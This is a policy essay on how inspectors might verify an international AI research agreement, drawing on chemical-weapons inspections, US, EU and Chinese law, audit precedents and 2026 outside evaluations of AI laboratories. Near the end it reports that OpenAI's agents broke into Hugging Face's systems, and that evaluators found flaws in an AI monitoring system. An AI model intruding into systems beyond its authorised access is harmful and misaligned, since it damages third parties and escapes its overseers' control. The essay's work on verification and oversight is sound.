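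An inspecting body may also receive evidence that other authorities collected. Mondaq's *Commission can use cartel intel from agencies* describes a case in which Italian tax officials found documents at the home and office of an employee of Pacific Fruit. The Court of Justice let the Commission use them against a cartel, and said that no general rule excludes information on the ground that another authority gathered it for a different purpose. A verification authority with the same freedom could evade the limits on its inspectors by letting the host state's police collect the information instead.

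The Dow Benelux rule would work well for other breaches of the agreement. If an inspector checking a training run came across restricted research, they could use the discovery only to request authority to investigate a new question. Following Deutsche Bahn, inspectors would know only the questions on their order, and the access log would show whether they had searched for anything else.

Neither case settles what inspectors should do about unrelated crimes, since the Commission was enforcing competition law in both. Inspectors should leave tax evasion or an expired visa out of their reports, to protect the employee and because frightened staff produce worse records. But the clause could let an inspector tell the host state about an immediate danger of death or serious injury, through a senior official who records the reason, and forbid any other use of the information.

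### United States: warrants, liability and free speech

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and a treaty cannot override it. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that workplace-safety inspectors need a warrant if a business refuses to let them in. Trades with a long history of close regulation, such as selling guns or alcohol, are an exception, but AI research has no such history.

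Congress had to fit international inspectors into these rules when it passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. Officials must first ask for the owner's consent, which the owner may withhold for any reason or none. If the owner refuses, a routine inspection requires an administrative warrant. A judge must issue it promptly if the government shows, among other things, that the site is subject to inspection and that inspectors chose it by the proper procedure. The government must also state the inspection's purpose and list the items, documents and areas to be searched. A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant, for which the government must show probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law.

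An AI agreement could reuse the routine procedure almost unchanged, with a question from Annex A as the purpose. Challenge inspections would be harder because the draft agreement's 24-hour deadline leaves little time to obtain a warrant, and the evidence may come from a foreign intelligence service that doesn't want an American judge to see it. The 1998 Act lets the judge hear the government without the company present, which saves time, but the government would still need evidence to show the judge.

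Some provisions of the Act would severely weaken AI inspections if Congress copied them. The Act bars inspections from extending to personnel data or research data unless the Convention requires it. Such data are of minor importance at a chemical plant but make up most of the evidence at an AI laboratory, so an AI agreement would have to expressly require access to them. The Act also lets the president refuse any inspection that he determines may threaten national security. Finally, it prohibits the government from requiring anyone to waive a constitutional right in exchange for a contract or other benefit. A similar rule for AI would prevent the government from making consent to searches a condition of federal contracts.

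Under the Act's liability section, a company can sue the United States if an international inspector takes or reveals its proprietary information, and the government cannot plead immunity. Once the company has presented enough initial evidence, the government must disprove the claim. The court considers, among other things, how valuable the information was and whether the technology appeared elsewhere a reasonable time after the inspection.

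That last test is hard to apply to algorithmic secrets, because rival laboratories may find the same method independently. If the government had the burden of proof, it might have to compensate a laboratory for a leak that never happened. If the burden stayed with the laboratory, it might never be able to prove that an inspector had remembered a sentence describing the method and repeated it.

The Act offers little protection against prosecution for unrelated wrongdoing. Federal employees and international inspectors who wilfully disclose confidential business information face up to five years in prison. But the confidentiality section in the U.S. Code also requires the government to disclose the information to other federal agencies to enforce "any other law". The same wording in an AI statute would cancel the ban on unrelated prosecution. American courts let officers who are lawfully on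 the premises seize evidence of a crime in plain view, so an AI statute would also have to restrict the federal officials who accompany inspectors.

The First Amendment, which protects speech, could void limits on publishing AI research, one of the obligations inspectors would check. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine a scheme that would classify AI research as the Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear research. They conclude that using it to stop publication would be a classic prior restraint, a ban on speech before it takes place. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher think the Constitution probably protects algorithms but not model weights, and that commercial research may receive less protection than academic work.

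Their paper covers free speech, administrative law and due process rather than searches, but its conclusion affects the purpose limit. If a court struck down the ban on publishing restricted methods, inspectors in the United States would no longer have grounds to ask who had published one. Other bans, such as the limit on training runs, might survive, which is a reason to list each obligation separately.

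### European Union: two laws with different gaps

Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation already contains a purpose limit. Organisations may collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. They may keep it in identifiable form only as long as those purposes require. Numbered questions and deletion dates would help an AI agreement meet these conditions.

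Under Article 48, a foreign authority's order to hand over personal data has legal force in the Union only if it is based on an international agreement, although the regulation also allows transfers on other grounds. An AI treaty that the Union or the member state had joined could provide that basis, but only for requests within the treaty's terms.

The regulation protects people, not trade secrets, which fall under Article 78 of the AI Act, the Union's main law on AI. Authorities that apply the Act must protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only data that are strictly necessary and must delete the data once they no longer need them. They may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the Union only under arrangements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. The draft agreement's unfiltered sharing would be hard to reconcile with that standard.

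However, the AI Act largely excludes research and development before a product reaches the market, and Article 78 binds only those involved in applying the Act. The Union would need a new law to impose similar duties on the verification authority.

### China: official approval and state secrets

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without government approval. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law has a similar rule for personal data. An international verification authority may not count as a foreign law-enforcement body, but fines under the Data Security Law can reach 5 million yuan, so a cautious company would probably wait for permission.

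If officials approved each request separately, they could choose what inspectors saw. Both laws require officials to handle foreign requests according to treaties that China has joined, so the agreement could require China to approve all the questions in Annex A in advance.

Inspectors may also face demands from their own governments. China's National Intelligence Law requires citizens and organisations to support state intelligence work, and under the draft agreement China and the United States would provide the auditors who work inside high-risk laboratories. Each country's national law would have to exempt its inspectors from any duty to tell an intelligence service what they learn.

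The state-secrets law, revised in 2024, is harder to plan for. It covers science and technology, and the secrecy authorities decide unclear cases, so they could classify a training method after inspectors had asked about it. The American president's power to refuse inspections would have much the same effect if Congress extended it to AI. Neither government is likely to give up such a power, but the agreement could require a state that uses it to offer, by a fixed date, another way of answering the inspectors' question. If the state did not, the authority would report the question to the other parties as unresolved.

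## Choosing the least invasive evidence that answers the question

A purpose limit determines which questions inspectors may ask, but several kinds of evidence can often answer the same question. To find out whether a team tested a restricted method, inspectors could read the code from a few experiments, or they could read everything the team wrote that year. The least-invasive-evidence standard requires them to use the least intrusive evidence able to give an answer. A treaty could express it as three conditions:

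> Inspectors may use a source of evidence only if (1) it can settle a question named in their request, alone or with evidence they already hold; (2) no less intrusive source can settle that question in time; and (3) the intrusion is proportionate to the suspected breach.

European courts apply similar tests to employers who monitor their staff. Each condition rules out requests that the others would allow. Recording a researcher's screen from today cannot reveal what she did last month, however serious the suspicion. Reading her mailbox might reveal it, but a log of her computing jobs might too, and would be less invasive. If the suspected breach is a declaration filed a week late, reading anyone's messages would be excessive, even if nothing else could explain the delay.

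The standard applies only to sources of evidence that could settle the question, so inspectors do not have to try weaker evidence first when it has no chance of doing so.

### The precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The best precedent is Article VIII(5) of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It requires the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, to verify compliance "in the least intrusive manner possible consistent with the timely and efficient accomplishment" of its objectives. The OPCW may request "only the information and data necessary" for its responsibilities.

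More detailed rules apply to challenge inspections, which one state can demand at any site in another. The US government publishes these rules as *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* on its US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Where possible, inspectors must begin with the least intrusive procedures they consider acceptable and move to more intrusive ones only as they consider necessary. They may not seek or record information clearly unrelated to the suspected breach, or keep material that later proves irrelevant.

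These rules cover the first two conditions of the standard but include no explicit proportionality test. They also let the inspection team decide when to go further. This power is modest at a chemical plant, where going further may mean sampling another tank, but at an AI laboratory it may mean opening someone's private messages. An AI agreement should therefore give that decision to somebody outside the team.

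### What each kind of evidence can prove

Drafters could rank the kinds of evidence as in this table, from least intrusive at the top to most intrusive at the bottom.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Public information and declarations | A mismatch between what a laboratory reports and what outsiders can see | Work that leaves no trace in either |
| Signed staff attestations and whistleblower reports | That named people accept liability for a statement, or that an insider suspects a breach | That the signers knew of every project, or that the insider is right |
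| Compute and job logs | When a job ran, on how many chips and from whose account | Which method it tested |
| Selected code | Which method a job used, if this is the code that ran | Who asked for the work, and why |
| Interviews | How the people involved explain the work | That the explanation is true |
| Selected messages | What they told one another before anyone asked | What they said in person or on private phones |
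| Whole mailboxes | Contacts and topics that a narrow search missed | Anything kept off the laboratory's systems |
| Continuous device capture | What someone does from now on | What they did before recording began |

The ladder ranks evidence by how much collecting it intrudes on people. A company would probably put code near the bottom, because a few lines may contain an algorithmic secret. A researcher who fears her own government may prefer having her messages searched to being interviewed with one of its officials in the room. Inspectors should therefore record both a request's place on the ladder and whose interests it affects.

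Public information can help inspectors detect violations. The IAEA already collects scientific literature for nuclear safeguards, and Scher expects that some people who break AI research limits for ideological reasons would publish their results. He also suggests testing AI models for gains in ability that the declarations don't explain. Such a gain could justify only a closer look, because researchers cannot yet reliably predict how changes in training affect a model's abilities.

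Declarations would be stronger if laboratories had to register their research plans in advance. Scher points out that a violation would then mean either that the authority had wrongly approved a plan or that someone had evaded registration, which would itself be a flagrant breach.

### Attestations and whistleblowers

An attestation is a signed statement that no restricted research is active or planned. Scher suggests that laboratories periodically submit attestations from at least five employees in different divisions. His model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law that requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify company accounts, with criminal penalties for false statements.

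He considers attestations inexpensive but ineffective against a highly competent violator. A laboratory with a secret project could pick signers who knew nothing about it. The authority could make this harder by choosing the signers itself and always including whoever runs the computing cluster, since that person would notice jobs that no project accounted for. Even then, an honest signature would prove only that the signer knew of no breach.

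Whistleblowers, by contrast, may know about a project that everybody else has missed. Scher ranks them, with intelligence gathering, as probably the most effective means of finding covert work, and regards them as minimally invasive. He proposes anonymous reporting channels and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. He also cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission's rewards programme, which pays people who report financial wrongdoing 10 to 30 per cent of the sanctions collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI authority that collected no fines would have to fund its rewards some other way.

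A whistleblower who copies a team's entire chat archive exposes many people and hands over far more than an inspector could have requested. The authority should open only the parts that bear on a permitted question and return or destroy the rest. An uncorroborated report should not be enough to open a mailbox, because the informant may be mistaken, resentful or interested mainly in the reward. Such a report could justify a check of job logs, which would often confirm or refute it without revealing the informant.

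### The doubt needed to go further

Before escalating to more intrusive evidence, an inspector should have to write down the doubt that weaker evidence has left, in a form that the new evidence could resolve. "Two jobs used a method that may be restricted, and we do not know what it was for" would qualify, but "we are not yet satisfied" would not. The IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives its inspectors wider access than the standard agreement, similarly requires the agency to give advance written notice of its reasons for seeking access and the activities it plans.

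| Evidence | Doubt needed | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations and attestations | None | Nobody, because the duty is permanent |
| Compute and job logs | None for totals; a mismatch for individual jobs | Lead inspector |
| Selected code | A job that no declared project explains | Lead inspector, with written reasons |
| Interviews | Code that could serve a lawful or a restricted purpose | Lead inspector, after notice to the employee |
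| Selected messages | Accounts that conflict with one another or with the code | A reviewer outside the inspection team |
| Whole mailboxes | Signs that people hid or deleted relevant messages | A judge whom the host state accepts |
| Continuous device capture | Strong evidence of restricted research that is still going on | The same judge, for a fixed period |

The thresholds are suggestions, and national law may add to them. In the United States, for example, a laboratory that refused consent could insist on a warrant well before inspectors asked for access to its mailboxes.

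### A worked case: 12 unexplained jobs

All the numbers in this case are invented. A laboratory employs 400 researchers, who run 4,000 computing jobs in a month. The meters on its cluster record more chip time than its declared projects account for. The inspectors want to know whether anyone tested a restricted method after the agreement took effect.

| Evidence | Whose data inspectors see | What they learn |
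|---|---|---|
| Declarations and meter readings | Nobody's | Some chip time has no explanation |
| Attestations | 5 signers | None of the signers knows of restricted research |
| Job logs | 400 people under code numbers, then 9 by name | 12 jobs match no declared project |
| Code from the 12 jobs | The same 9 | 10 jobs were lawful work filed under the wrong project; 2 changed the training method |
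| Interviews | 3 of the 9 | One calls the change a repair; another remembers it as an attempt to save computation |
| 14 days of project messages | The 9, plus 6 colleagues who wrote to them | An engineer reported a fault on new chips two days before the jobs and proposed the change as a repair |
| Whole mailboxes for a year | The 9, plus up to 1,350 correspondents | Not needed |
| Continuous capture of every researcher's device | All 400, plus anyone whose messages appear on their screens | Could not answer a question about past jobs |

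Inspectors can reduce intrusion most by changing how they read the job logs. A complete log would show when each of the 400 researchers worked and on what. If the laboratory replaces names with code numbers, a program can match jobs to declared projects and flag the 12 that do not fit. Inspectors then need the names of only the nine researchers who ran those jobs, and the other 391 stay anonymous.

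The last evidence inspectors read in this case is a set of 600 project messages written by 15 people. If each of the nine people sent and received 50 messages a working day, their mailboxes would hold 112,500 messages from a single year, nearly 190 times as many. The figure of 1,350 correspondents assumes that each of the nine writes to 150 others, with no overlap. In practice many would overlap, but some would be relatives, doctors and lawyers with no connection to the laboratory.

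Whether the inspectors needed the messages depends on how the agreement defines restricted research. If the definition covers any method that sharply reduces training computation, whatever its purpose, the inspectors could run the changed code and measure its effect. The engineers' intentions would be irrelevant, so the request for messages would fail the standard's second condition. A definition based on measurable effects therefore protects staff privacy better than one based on purpose, although it may restrict some innocent repairs.

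The size of the possible breach matters too. If each job used eight H100s for 12 hours, all 12 together would stay below the draft agreement's 10^22 threshold for approval. But useful methods can come from experiments this small, so a possible breach on this scale could justify reading two weeks of messages on one project. Reading a year of nine people's correspondence would be hard to justify.

### Managed access

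The laboratory in this case might agree to answer the question but object to showing the code. Managed access is the usual way to handle that objection in arms control. Under the Convention's rules for challenge inspections, the host may:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover displays, stores and equipment
- log off computers
- limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present
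- have inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings to enter
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of a site.

Most of these measures have a counterpart in an AI laboratory. A test that shows only whether code contains a restricted method resembles the limited chemical analysis. Inspectors could pick 5 of 50 code libraries at random, and a single inspector could read the passage that contains an algorithmic secret. The exception is logging off the computers, which drafters should not copy. Chemical inspectors can still examine the pipes and tanks when the computers are logged off, but at an AI laboratory the computers hold the evidence.

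The Chemical Weapons Convention, as reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires the host to allow as much access as it can, taking account of constitutional limits on searches and of property rights. If the host gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to offer another way of settling the concern. It must also try to show that anything it has covered is unrelated to the suspected breach, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The host may take measures to protect national security, but not to hide a violation.

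Article 7 of the IAEA's Additional Protocol lets a state ask for managed access to protect commercially sensitive information, to prevent the spread of knowledge useful for making weapons, or to meet safety and security requirements. The arrangements must not stop the agency from doing what is necessary to give credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. A state can identify in advance the places where it may want managed access. An AI laboratory could do the same when it first declares its projects.

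In the worked case, the laboratory could hide the names of its datasets and the settings of its model, then run the two disputed jobs and the unmodified method in front of inspectors. If the jobs needed the same computation as the unmodified method to reach the same result, the inspectors would have their answer without reading the code. They would still need proof that the laboratory had originally run this same code.

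### The clock, and what happens if doubt remains

The Convention gives the host at least 12 hours' notice of the site before inspectors reach the country's point of entry. The two sides may then argue about the site's boundary, but the host must provide access within 108 hours of the team's arrival. With the minimum notice, a host could keep inspectors out for 120 hours after learning which site they wanted to inspect. Most declared plants must open much sooner, about 39 hours after the minimum notice. The inspection itself may last up to 84 hours unless the host agrees to more.

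During the wait, the host must record vehicles leaving the site until inspectors reach the boundary and take over. People leaving on foot may not be inspected. These precautions make sense for drums of chemicals, but a researcher can send a file over a network or walk out with a drive in a pocket. The draft AI agreement's 24-hour deadline suits digital evidence better, but is still long enough for someone to erase a disk.

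If doubt remains, the Convention does not treat the inspected state as guilty. The inspectors' report must describe how much access and cooperation they received and how far this let them do their job. The OPCW's 41-state Executive Council then considers whether a breach occurred and whether the accusing state abused its right to request an inspection. The Council can ask the inspected state to correct the problem by a set date, inform all the parties or recommend action to their full conference. It takes especially grave and urgent cases to the United Nations General Assembly and Security Council.

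The same Council can stop a challenge inspection before it starts, but only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Under the draft AI agreement's unanimity rule, by contrast, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own laboratories.

### A right that no state has used

These rules are more useful as a model for drafting than as evidence of what works in practice, because inspectors have never carried out a challenge inspection. The director-general reported in the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) that no state had requested one since the Convention took effect in 1997. Governments had instead asked for other missions, including in Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Fifty-one states still had not told the organisation where inspectors should enter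 their countries.

The record appears to have held through November 2026, despite a serious dispute over Sudan. The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026) reports that the United States accused Sudan's army of using chemical weapons and demanded immediate inspections. Sudan denied the accusation. The Leader's *No Seat in The Hague* (2026) reports that by 24 November states had asked Sudan for clarification under Article IX, a milder step, and the OPCW's director-general had said that its answers lacked detail. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain urged Sudan to complete its own investigation.

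By then, investigators had learned about as much as they could without access. The Leader describes a report by former OPCW officials who interviewed eight Sudanese witnesses in Nairobi. They found credible evidence that people had been exposed to toxic chemicals, but could not establish which chemicals or whether anyone had used them as weapons. Starting with less invasive evidence is of little help if nobody will move to more invasive methods when that evidence falls short.

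*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) argues that challenge inspections go unused when the suspected violator has a powerful patron. It proposes that anomalies in computing should trigger an AI inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. The article came out of a two-day research event and gives no case-by-case evidence that patrons are the reason, but automatic triggers would suit the lower part of the ladder. In the worked case, the unexplained chip time could open an inquiry by itself. Automatic triggers would not help with experiments on unmonitored chips.

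### Warning a violator

The main objection to the ladder is that it gives a guilty laboratory advance warning. In the worked case, the laboratory learns of the inquiry when inspectors ask about the 12 jobs. If inspectors then spend two weeks on logs, code and interviews, its staff have two weeks to delete the messages. The Convention's clarification procedure is slower still, since a state has 10 days to answer each request. A well-executed deletion may also leave no evidence, whereas chemicals can leave traces in soil or on a wall after a clean-up.

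One answer is to let inspectors skip steps when they would lose the evidence by waiting. The IAEA must normally let a state explain an inconsistency before requesting access, unless it considers that the delay would defeat the purpose of the access. Even then, it cannot draw a conclusion until the state has had a chance to respond. For AI, the exception should require a specific sign that evidence is at risk, such as a sudden change in deletion settings. Any digital file is easy to delete, so without this requirement inspectors could invoke the exception every time.

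Preservation orders would make the laboratory keep its records while inspectors work through the less intrusive evidence. The order should cover all the material that inspectors might later need, but give them no right to read it. It works well against routine deletion and against staff who fear prosecution for destroying evidence, but does little against a laboratory that has already decided to break the agreement. It also alerts the laboratory that it is under suspicion. A permanent duty to keep project messages for, say, a year would avoid this, but would create a larger store of private messages that could be stolen, including those of people whom nobody suspects.

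**Sealed copies** deal with deliberate deletion more effectively. Every night, the laboratory would copy its project records into an encrypted archive on its own premises that neither it nor the authority could open alone. Anything deleted after the first question would survive in the archive. The archive would have to be split by project and date so that opening it for 14 days of messages would not expose everything else. A digital fingerprint of the records would expose less and reveal later changes, but it could not recover a missing message. Neither method would capture a conversation on a private phone.

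**Random deep checks** do not depend on suspicion, so they give no warning. The IAEA may carry out some of its routine inspections unannounced, on the principle of random sampling. In the worked case, inspectors who examined the code behind 200 of the month's 4,000 jobs would have a 46 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 12 unexplained jobs (1 − 0.95^12). Reading the messages of 10 of the 400 researchers would give only a 21 per cent chance of reaching at least one of the nine people involved, and most of those searched would be uninvolved. Random checks should therefore be limited to code. They also work only if inspectors can recognise a restricted method in the code.

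**Adverse inference** means treating a refusal as evidence of a breach. Its weight depends on how often innocent laboratories refuse, which they may do for good reasons, such as protecting an unpublished method or obeying a government order. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 per cent of laboratories under inquiry have broken the agreement, and that 80 per cent of violators and 20 per cent of innocent laboratories refuse to show their code. A refusal then raises the chance of a breach from 10 to 31 per cent, so the laboratory is still more likely to be innocent than guilty.

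The duty to offer an alternative makes refusal more informative. An innocent laboratory that cannot show its code should usually be willing to run it in front of inspectors, or to let one inspector read it. If only 2 per cent of innocent laboratories reject every reasonable alternative, against 60 per cent of violators, rejection raises the chance of a breach to 77 per cent. That could justify asking a judge for more intrusive evidence, but it would not prove a violation. If the host state blocked that as well, the authority should report the question as unresolved and list the alternatives the host turned down.

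## Research records and source code

When neither a test run nor a log with the names removed can settle the inspectors' question, someone has to read the code, experiment logs or research notes themselves. This usually happens in a reading room, where inspectors have view-only access to files on the laboratory's own computer. American courts have long used such rooms for source code, and audit regulators use a version of them. In 2026, AI laboratories let outside evaluators read internal records under some of the same controls.

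### What each control stops, and what it costs

| Control | What it stops | What it costs the inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Host-owned computers | Copying files to an inspector's own machine | The host supplies the tools and may see what inspectors search for |
| Supervised rooms without phones or cameras | Photographs and recordings | Work happens in one place, during office hours |
| View-only access | Taking files away to study or share | Inspectors cannot recheck the evidence later or show it to a colleague |
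| Limited notes | Copying out code by hand | Findings rest on summaries that others cannot check |
| Escorts | Straying into other projects | Staff may not speak freely in front of an escort |
| Named readers | A secret spreading through the authority | The host may reject the best specialists |
| Bars on later work for rivals | Selling or using a remembered method | Fewer experts will take the job |

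The main difficulty in inspecting source code is often the time it takes. If a laboratory's training code ran to 500,000 lines and an inspector read 300 lines an hour (both figures are invented), reading all of it would take 1,667 hours, or about 208 working days. Inspectors therefore need to search the code, compare versions and run parts of it, and on a laboratory's own computer they depend on the laboratory for the tools. A dishonest laboratory could supply a search program that skips certain files. The authority could instead bring its own software, which the laboratory's engineers would check before installing and keep after the inspection.

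Inspectors also need to know that nobody has rewritten the code for their visit. The laboratory's scheduling software could compute a digital fingerprint of the code whenever a job starts and send it to the authority the same day. Months later, the computer in the reading room would compute the fingerprint again, and the two should match. The authority would learn almost nothing about the method from the fingerprint. A match would not prove that the job ran that code, because a violator could have fingerprinted harmless code instead. To prove what ran, inspectors would need to rerun the job or have monitoring hardware on the chips.

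The computer can also reveal what the inspectors suspect, because it records their searches. A guilty laboratory could use that record to decide which files to alter next. The access log has to include the searches, so the system should encrypt them and release them to the laboratory only after the finding.

Limits on notes make disputed findings hard to check. If an inspector may write "this job changes the order of the training data" but may not copy the lines that do it, everyone else has to take the inspector's word. One solution is a sealed exhibit. The inspector marks the passage, the laboratory stores an encrypted copy on its premises, and the report cites the exhibit by number. A second reader can then open the exhibit in the same room.

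Naming the readers in advance lets the host object to them. States already have this right over nuclear and chemical inspectors, and in September 2023 Iran used it to exclude about a third of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors assigned to the country. Few people can recognise a new training method, so a handful of refusals could leave an AI inspection with nobody competent to read the code. The agreement could let a host reject a fixed share of the names, provided enough specialists in each field remained.

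Only the last two controls in the table do much about what readers remember. A bar on later work should last about as long as the secret would have, which was 6 to 18 months in the earlier invented example. The authority would probably have to pay former readers during the bar. If it employed 100 readers who each stayed four years (again invented), 25 would leave every year, and a two-year bar on full pay would mean paying 50 former readers at any time. A bar imposed only by an employment contract might fail in California, where state law voids most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor, so a treaty or federal statute would have to impose it.

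### Terms from AI copyright cases

In an American civil suit, each side must let the other see relevant evidence, even if they compete. A judge can issue a protective order that limits who sees the evidence and what they may do with it. The federal court for northern California, which covers San Francisco and Silicon Valley, publishes a model order for cases about patents and trade secrets, with detailed terms for source code:

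- The company puts the code on a secured computer without internet access, in a secured room, in a form the other side can search.
- The other side may not copy the code to any device. It may ask for paper copies of limited portions for court filings and expert reports.
- The company may watch the readers, but only to make sure that they do not record, copy or transmit the code.
- The readers' side keeps a record of everyone who has inspected the code.
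- An outside expert may not be a past or current employee of a competitor, or expect to become one. The company learns the expert's name and recent clients beforehand, and may object.
- People who see certain technical secrets may not help to draft patents in the same field until two years after the case ends.

The limit on watching would be worth copying almost word for word, because it lets the company guard its code without studying its opponent's reasoning.

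In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors who accused OpenAI of training on their books without permission agreed to similar terms. Under the protocol the parties filed in September 2024, the authors' lawyers and experts could inspect training data on an offline computer at a site OpenAI controlled. They had to show identification, sign a visitors' log and leave phones and cameras outside. They could take notes on a separate computer but could not copy any of the data into those notes.

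Inspectors could lose work stored on a host's machine, as happened to lawyers in a related case. Lawyers for *The New York Times* and other newspapers had spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data on two virtual machines provided by the company. In November 2024 they told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased their programs and search results from one of the machines. The company recovered much of the material, but without the folder structure and file names that made it useful. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a settings change that the newspapers had requested. An international inspection would need a backup of the inspectors' work that the host could not delete, because a suspicious government would be less likely to accept that such a loss was accidental.

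Protective orders work partly because a judge can punish anyone who breaks them. An expert who leaks code risks being held in contempt and losing future work. International officials usually have immunity from national courts for their official acts, so the same terms would have less force against an inspector unless the authority waived that immunity.

### The audit protocol between the United States and China

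The closest precedent for an agreement between the United States and China to let inspectors read laboratory records comes from accounting. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American audit regulator, inspects the auditors of companies listed on American exchanges, wherever they work. China kept it out for more than a decade, partly by arguing that audit papers could contain state secrets. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would eventually ban trading in companies whose auditors the PCAOB could not fully inspect, which threatened about 200 Chinese companies.

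The PCAOB and two Chinese authorities, the securities regulator and the finance ministry, signed a protocol on 26 August 2022. The PCAOB said that it alone would choose which firms and audits to examine, and that its staff would see complete, unredacted audit papers, keep what they needed and interview the auditors directly. They would have view-only access to a few kinds of information, such as some personal data. The Chinese securities regulator said that the PCAOB would obtain the papers through Chinese regulators and that Chinese officials would take part in the interviews. Both accounts may be accurate, since Chinese officials could hand over the complete papers and still know what was in them.

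More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits, four by KPMG's mainland firm and four by PwC's Hong Kong firm. In seven of them, the staff found that the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions. The PCAOB declared in December 2022 that it had full access. It kept inspecting in mainland China and Hong Kong in 2023 and 2024, and the declaration still stood in 2025. The PCAOB can reverse it at any time, and two years of blocked access would lead to a trading ban.

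Eight audits are too few to judge Chinese accounting by, and the PCAOB tends to pick risky ones, but they show that inspectors could find serious faults with view-only access to the most personal material. The restriction hindered them little because inspectors seldom need a client's identity number to judge whether an audit was sound. In an AI laboratory, however, view-only access would have to cover the material that inspectors most need to study.

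The protocol also had two advantages that an AI agreement might lack. The United States could punish a refusal at once by closing its stock markets to Chinese companies, and some of the companies with the most to hide from a foreign government could leave those markets. Two weeks before the signing, five state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would withdraw from the New York Stock Exchange. They cited costs and low trading volumes, but leaving also put their later audit papers beyond the PCAOB's reach. A treaty on AI research could not let the most sensitive laboratories withdraw like this.

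### The access that AI laboratories gave in 2026

Two American non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, did much of the outside evaluation inside AI laboratories in 2026, under several sets of terms. METR tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they could be, and Redwood studies how to keep control of models that might act against their developers.

| Arrangement | Who read, and for how long | What the company could remove | What the readers could disclose about removals |
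|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March | METR, one month | Any non-public information about itself | Any that METR judged highly relevant to its conclusions |
| OpenAI, after the Hugging Face incident | METR and Redwood, six days over three visits | Non-public information | That nothing else important to their conclusions was missing |
| OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August | One researcher from each, three weeks | Sensitive information | Nothing |
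| Anthropic, 12 August to 29 October | METR, about 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | Any non-public information | Whether it had used this right, and whether findings depended on what it removed |
| Anthropic, announced 15 October | Six METR staff | Narrow categories | METR's objections, without the withheld content |

The OpenAI exercise of July and August came closest to a reading room. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood tested an arrangement giving their researchers access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany both researchers on site, where they used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which the public got only a broad summary. The two organisations could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though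 they said they expected more transparency in future.

An earlier exercise at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also restricted what the evaluator's own staff could read. According to METR (2026), Anthropic received a 26-page report, and only some METR staff received a redacted version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the pilot with four companies, which gave METR their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies could not veto the public report, but until a company approved the use of its information, it could withdraw without anyone outside being told.

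The Hugging Face investigation shows how outside investigators can receive incomplete records. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, METR and Redwood went to OpenAI to study what the agents had done. Reuters reported that the two organisations had planned a two-day visit but noticed gaps in the data and returned twice, receiving a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. Inspectors in a reading room have the same problem, because the host decides which files to load onto the computer. They could check those files against meter readings or a sealed archive.

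Anthropic's October arrangement relies more on rules about people than on the room. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wrote that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so it would let evaluators see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture (the design of the model's network).

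Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR's team also keeps its work separate from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see it. These rules would be useful to a verification authority, except the one on architecture, since a new architecture may itself be restricted research.

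The longer study, from August to October, shows how much a company may want to redact even when it has invited the reviewers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR held about fifteen interviews, reviewed data on computing, staffing and AI use, and took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

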